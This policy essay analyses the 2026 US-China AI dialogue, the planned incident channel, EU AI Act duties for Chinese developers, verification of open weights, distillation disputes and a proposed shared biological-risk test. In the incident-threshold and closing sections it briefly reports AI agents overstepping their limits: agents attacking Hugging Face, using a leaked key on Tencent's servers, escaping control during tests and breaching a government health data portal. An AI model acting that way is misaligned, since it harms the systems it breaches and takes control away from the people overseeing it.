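After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the dialogue's first session took place around Xi's visit to Washington in September.

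At the end of that visit, the two governments published nearly identical sentences. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese text, printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" where the American text uses "SI", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so the difference is harmless. Neither government mentioned common tests or limits in these sentences.

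The two leaders had also asked for different things on AI. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

In remarks prepared for a New York audience on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the US and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be a real start on shared test methods.

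Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks. Neither the reported Chinese account nor the September announcements mentioned an exchange of test methods, which Bessent had said he expected. Officials may still be arranging one quietly, but neither government has confirmed it.

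In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But within a day, back in Washington on 20 November, he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His two statements are compatible if he wants a deal with China alone.

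The same day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a written agreement would cover only military use and would not change what DeepSeek tests before it publishes a model.

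Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they named the institutions that will exchange tests and set a date for the first exchange, that would be much better evidence of progress than another general promise.

### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the most practical result of the talks so far. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for it to work, both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to a state office rather than the federal government. China's planning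 agency has only promised to introduce a reporting requirement.

Experts expect different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably meet that threshold, and the use of a leaked key by agents on Tencent's servers might too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Tencent case would then clearly not count, and the Hugging Face attack might not.

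A low threshold for reporting would produce many reports of small failures, which would help both sides learn but also expose companies' mistakes to a rival government. A high threshold would protect secrets, but the staff handling the reports might have nothing to do for years and be out of practice when an emergency came. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis, which favours a fairly low threshold.

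### What the EU asks of a Chinese developer

The EU can set standards for Chinese developers without China's agreement, because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate other models.

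A common estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU threshold. If the estimate that ChinaTalk cites is right, the largest Chinese training runs have since reached about 2 × 10^25, about twice the threshold.

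Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some duties, but only if the model does not pose systemic risk:

| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Tests under attack, and steps to reduce severe risks | No | Yes |
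| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model against theft and tampering | No | Yes |

The Commission also does not consider a licence open if it requires some users to obtain a separate commercial agreement, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably disqualify the model from the exemption anyway.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, and none is known to have joined since. They can comply in another way, but then they have to convince the Commission that it is good enough. DeepSeek's policy could help it prepare for this, although a policy alone would not satisfy the duties to test models and report incidents.

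Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alibaba's annual revenue is about one trillion yuan, so its maximum fine would be around 30 billion yuan if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue.

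Alibaba has data centres in Frankfurt and ByteDance runs TikTok's European business from Dublin, so both have assets or business in the EU that they could lose. Collecting a fine from a Chinese company without EU offices would be much harder, because a Chinese court is unlikely to help. The company's required representative gives the Commission a point of contact, but no company assets to seize.

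European customers are a better source of pressure. If a developer excludes the EU from its licence, a European company that builds the model into a product takes over the developer's duties. Few companies would want to test a model they did not make for severe risks. They would probably choose a supplier that complies, which would give a Chinese developer that wants European business a reason to comply.

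But a developer can also give up the European market. Tencent's licences for several earlier Hunyuan models excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea. If others did the same, European companies would have fewer Chinese models to choose from, but an attacker in Europe could still ignore the licence and download the weights. DeepSeek's concessions to the Italian authorities suggest that it values European users, but complying with the AI Act would be far more burdensome than those concessions.

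### What outsiders can check

Open weights make one part of verification unusually easy. Anyone can compare digital fingerprints of the published files to confirm that two testers have the same model, and then repeat a test without the developer's help. CAISI, for example, did not need DeepSeek's permission to run V4-Pro on servers it chose.

Chinese testers cannot do the same with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, because those models' weights are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not officially offer their services in China. Concordia still tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, but without access to its weights. Mutual inspections would therefore require American companies to give up more secrecy than Chinese ones.

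Checks on published weights also come too late to prevent a dangerous release. To verify a limit in advance, an inspector would need access to the unreleased model. The developer could let the inspector run an agreed set of tests in a secure room and record the model's fingerprint. After the release, anyone could check whether the public files had the same fingerprint, which would show that the developer had published the version that passed.

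This procedure would not reveal a second, more dangerous model that the developer kept for itself or its government. To find one, inspectors would have to know where all the advanced chips are and what they are being used for, and neither country has agreed to such monitoring. A rule about publishing weights is therefore much easier to verify than a rule about training. Inspectors could feasibly check DeepSeek's release policy, but verifying Amodei's proposed slowdown would require far more intrusive inspections.

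### Copied answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often do this with their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts it had found. By its count, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

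Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot examine. None of the three companies is known to have responded to them in detail. Earlier, while Nature was reviewing DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company's researchers denied that R1 had learned from copied OpenAI reasoning, but acknowledged that their training data from the web could include text written by AI models.

Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer can collect answers about programming without copying refusals. But the developer could still add its own safeguards, and copying would not excuse it from doing so.

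For safety standards, the main damage is to trust. If OpenAI gave a Chinese institute thousands of its model's answers to document a test, someone could use them to train a competing model. The two sides could avoid this by sharing the tasks and scores but keeping the answers private. They would then have to rely more on each other's scoring, unless a third country checked it.

### Chips, secret flaws and old weights

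On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The administration was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Bessent said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

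A Chinese developer has good reason to fear sharing a bad test result with an American institute, because Washington could use it to justify further restrictions, whether or not the institute intended that. In theory, the United States could also offer easier access to chips in return for inspections. But Trump said he would be content for China to get no American chips, so he does not seem to have such a bargain in mind.

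Cyber tests also raise a legal problem. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, people may not pass undisclosed software flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese tester's model found a new flaw in the Chrome browser, the tester could tell Google but not CAISI. Western intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret too. Testers could use flaws that are already public, as Moonshot did, but this shows less about whether a model can discover new ones.

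Published weights are a further obstacle to agreement because nobody can recall them. Negotiators would probably hesitate to ban a new model that is no more capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights are already public. As developers publish more capable models during the talks, the lowest capability limit that negotiators can realistically set rises.

### Rivalry and shared danger

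Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States does not want to give up its advantage, China does not want a rule that keeps it in second place, and each has to worry that the other will break the rule in secret.

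This argument is strong against an agreement to slow development but much weaker against narrow measures, which rivals can accept without changing who is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and both kept building missiles. Similarly, a shared test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would not make either country's models less useful. McGuire himself said that talks could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

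The case for limited agreement is that China and the United States are exposed to the same failures and have reason to want fewer of them, even if they do not trust each other. OpenAI and Tencent have both lost control of agents during tests, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Criminals have used models from both countries.

However, some dangers threaten one country more than the other. Beijing may benefit from spying like the Chinese-linked campaign that CrowdStrike reported in October. American agencies also have uses for models that can hack, so neither government is likely to give up such models just because criminals use them too.

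The two governments' common interest is weakest in cybersecurity, where developers have the best tests and have made nearly all their cuts. It is stronger in biology, because an epidemic would not stay in one country, and in loss of control, because neither government wants agents that ignore its orders. Tests in these two fields are less developed, but an agreement on them would threaten fewer state interests.

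The American and Chinese governments could begin by asking their developers to run the same biological-risk test on each model, with its refusals removed, before publishing its weights. Each government would tell the other only which model its developers had tested, when, and whether the model had passed. Neither would have to reveal its hacking capabilities or admit inspectors, and either could repeat the other's test once the weights were public. The arrangement would mostly cover Chinese models, because the leading American ones are closed, so China could reasonably ask for something in return.
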